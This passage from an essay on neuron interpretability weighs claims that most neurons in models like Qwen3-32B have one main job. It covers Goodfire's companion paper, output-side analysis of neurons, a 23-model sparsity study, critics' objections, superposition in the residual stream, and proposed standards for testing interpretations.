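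Neurons in open language models such as Qwen3-32B can have positive or negative activations, and Cammarata counts the two signs, or "poles", separately. The essay's most quoted number is that roughly 90% of Qwen3-32B's poles have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, by contrast, an Anthropic rater could form no hypothesis about a typical neuron in a small model, and Cammarata's project at OpenAI counted about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

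Some of that gap must come from the definition. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and says that the share depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what one counts as a single thing. For example, a *Titanic* neuron activates strongly for the ship and weakly for other voyages and steam engines, which could count as one job or several. In smaller samples limited to strong activations, the share of neurons that weren't arbitrary mixtures was closer to 97%. Because the share changes this much with the threshold, it can't settle whether neurons are clean, and the essay advises readers not to rely on it too much.

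### The companion paper

Goodfire published its methods on 10 November. Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model divides most of its neurons into groups called experts, and a router chooses a few experts for each token. The team named three findings that would have counted against neurons: that they rarely have identifiable roles, that no short description covers what activates them, or that descriptions are too vague to predict their activity.

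The team switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert neurons in every forward pass. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9%. This test is a useful answer to the criticism of studying only strong activations because it measures how much the model relies on the weak ones.

For each neuron, they then traced which earlier neurons activated it and which later ones used its output, and grouped the cases with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or had one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. A Colorado neuron, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

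Finally, AI agents investigated neurons and wrote descriptions, which the team tested in three ways:

1. A language model used the description to judge whether the neuron would activate in a passage. It was 95% accurate when the alternatives were random text.
2. A language model predicted the neuron's activation on each token, and the team put those predictions in place of the real activations. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, measured against the most that any such repair could achieve.
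3. Agents used the description to write new text. Some of it activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first result is the least impressive because random text is an easy test, as it was for GPT-2's neuron descriptions. The second is much better evidence because it measures whether the description captures what the rest of the model uses. The third gives language researchers a counterpart to feature visualization.

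The paper's circuit analysis also includes baselines with random directions. This control is important because an arbitrary combination of Qwen's neurons might also have only a few modes, just as random directions in BERT had looked interpretable. The headline figures show that descriptions of neurons can be accurate, but they don't include this comparison. A supporter of autoencoders could accept that result and still think that another set of directions would have better descriptions.

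### Looking at what a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, studied what a neuron contributes, whereas most earlier studies examined what activates it. An active neuron in a transformer adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap interpreted this output with a tool called the J-lens and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off and moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

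In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, one neuron is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John". Judged only by its inputs, the neuron looks as arbitrary as the one for cats and cars, and an automatic description based on those inputs didn't mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons add two unrelated concepts together in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. If a neuron stored both cats and cars in superposition, its fixed output would contain some of each, so it would add a little "car" every time it responded to a cat, and other neurons would have to cancel the error. The result suggests that this seldom happens, although the count would miss any second concept that the J-lens fails to reveal.

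They also addressed two other reasons for abandoning neurons. The first was that representations seemed to change from layer to layer. They found that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it across most layers. The second was that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. They confirmed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but found that most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

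### Twenty-three models

The sparsity figure in Goodfire's paper comes from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) reversed the test by fixing the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measuring how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token. Seventeen were dense models, which use all their neurons on every token, and six were mixtures of experts.

In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number of neurons needed still rose, because the models grew faster than the share fell.

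| Dense family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had a perfect one-line description, accounting for a single token this completely would mean considering 286,000 activations. Goodfire's test suggests that one can ignore more than nine tenths of the activations, but in the dense Gemma models one must keep between a fifth and two fifths. Weak activations are therefore harder to dismiss in dense models, and Qwen3-32B, the source of the 90% estimate, is dense.

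The Goodfire figure also excludes the model's shared expert, which is active on every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. inneratom-ai calculated that, with the shared expert included, their procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together reduces the share needed to 12%.

Another complication is that a router sorts tokens before they reach any expert neuron. In two other mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons looked unusually selective, but the neurons looked almost as selective when the group sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering program. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from the sorting. The group hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

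None of this measures what the neurons mean, because a neuron can be rarely active and still respond to unrelated things. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% claim.

### The objections

Several prominent researchers responded to Cammarata's essay within days. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) cites three replies from MIT Technology Review's coverage. Christopher Potts called the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall outlook. According to the subheading of IBTimes UK's *Neural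 Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), Nanda also objected that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far.

All three spoke before the November papers. Potts's first complaint is somewhat weaker now that there are experiments to argue about. Hilton's is as strong as before, because a list of neuron descriptions doesn't explain how the network works as a whole, just as a dictionary doesn't explain the plot of a novel. Cammarata conceded to MIT Technology Review that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

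Another worry is which text researchers test neurons on. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that people wanted interpretability in order to anticipate unexpected behaviour, so success on familiar text isn't enough. The post proposes testing descriptions of neurons on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, strings known to make models malfunction, and malicious prompts. Asking for such varied tests is reasonable, because BERT's neurons had appeared to mean different things in different datasets. The post also suggests checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt.

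### Superposition somewhere else

Superposition could be common even if each neuron responded to only one feature. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines superposition as a network representing more features than its activations have dimensions. This can happen in any set of activations, including the residual stream, which doesn't have neurons of its own.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition happens in the residual stream rather than in the MLP layers, which are the layers of ordinary neurons. The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it, so it needs compression more. Superposition everywhere would create too much noise, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. Linsefors also cites a Goodfire method for splitting a model's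 weights into components, which found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If those layers held many more features than neurons, one would expect more active components than neurons.

In a 2,304-dimensional stream like Gemma 2 2B's, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√2,304, or 1/48. A later neuron that reads one direction therefore picks up about 2% of the signal from each unrelated neuron. This noise grows roughly with the square root of the number of unrelated neurons active, so when 2,304 are active at equal strength, it is typically as large as the signal. Training can produce directions that interfere less than random ones, but it can't eliminate the interference completely.

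This matters for reading a transformer's weights. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, point out that even perfectly clean features would have to communicate through the narrow residual stream, so the weights between them would still contain interference. The paper came out two months before Cammarata's essay and assumes that neurons are polysemantic, but its point about the stream holds whether or not they are.

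InceptionV1 has no residual stream, which is the part of a transformer where compression is most likely, although some of its branches pass their input through a narrower layer first. Researchers can therefore learn little about compression in the residual stream from InceptionV1's car neuron, whatever is true of that neuron.

### Which check would have caught it

Olah and colleagues already had two ways to test the disputed examples, both among the seven arguments they gave for curve detectors in the same essay. For the cat and car neuron, they could have drawn simple shapes, as they had drawn curves, and looked for one that activated the neuron without any cat or car. They would have had to guess the right shape, but photographs that moderately activated the neuron, of the kind used in *Curve Detectors*, might have suggested it. For the car circuit, they could have looked for later neurons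 that used the stored car feature, as they had for curves.

*Zoom In* presented the curve detectors as a claim to be proved and the car circuit as an illustration, but readers then built on the illustration. Reporting how many such circuits the group had looked for and how many it had found would have helped, because a single striking example from a network with around 10,000 neurons is weak evidence for a general principle.

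Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, propose a standard that fits the case. Their title refers to a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions. Nobody had corrected for the thousands of comparisons involved. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each finding against explicit alternative explanations. In this case there were at least three, and they make different predictions:

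| Explanation | A drawn V shape without a cat or car | Later neurons that recover the car | A better-designed network of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Weak response | Should exist | Still mixes unrelated things |
| A shared visual property | Strong response | Not needed | May keep the neuron, with a clear meaning |
| Poor learning in deep layers | No clear prediction | Not needed | Mixes much less |

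Cammarata's evidence in the last two columns favours the second and third explanations. The drawn-shape test is the easiest of these tests to run, and the V-shape interpretation needs it as much as the original interpretation did.

Results from toy models also need to be checked against alternative explanations. One small network appeared to compute 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, which looked like superposition. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced the network's performance advantage to noise that mixed the inputs and so changed the network's training targets. When the researchers removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared.

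The 2026 claims meet more of these standards than the 2020 ones did. Goodfire's companion paper stated what would have counted against it, measured the effect of what it ignored, and included random directions. Within three weeks, an outside group tried one of its measurements on 22 other models and found a pattern that the original paper had missed. The claims about InceptionV1 are less secure. "Easily interpretable" is a judgement, and people have been confident about features that they turned out to understand poorly. Readers can browse the retrained network, but a stronger test is possible, and vision researchers have had most of it ready since 2020. It would ask people who don't know which network they are looking at to predict activations, including weak ones, on new photographs. They would do this for the network's neurons and for random directions in the same layer.
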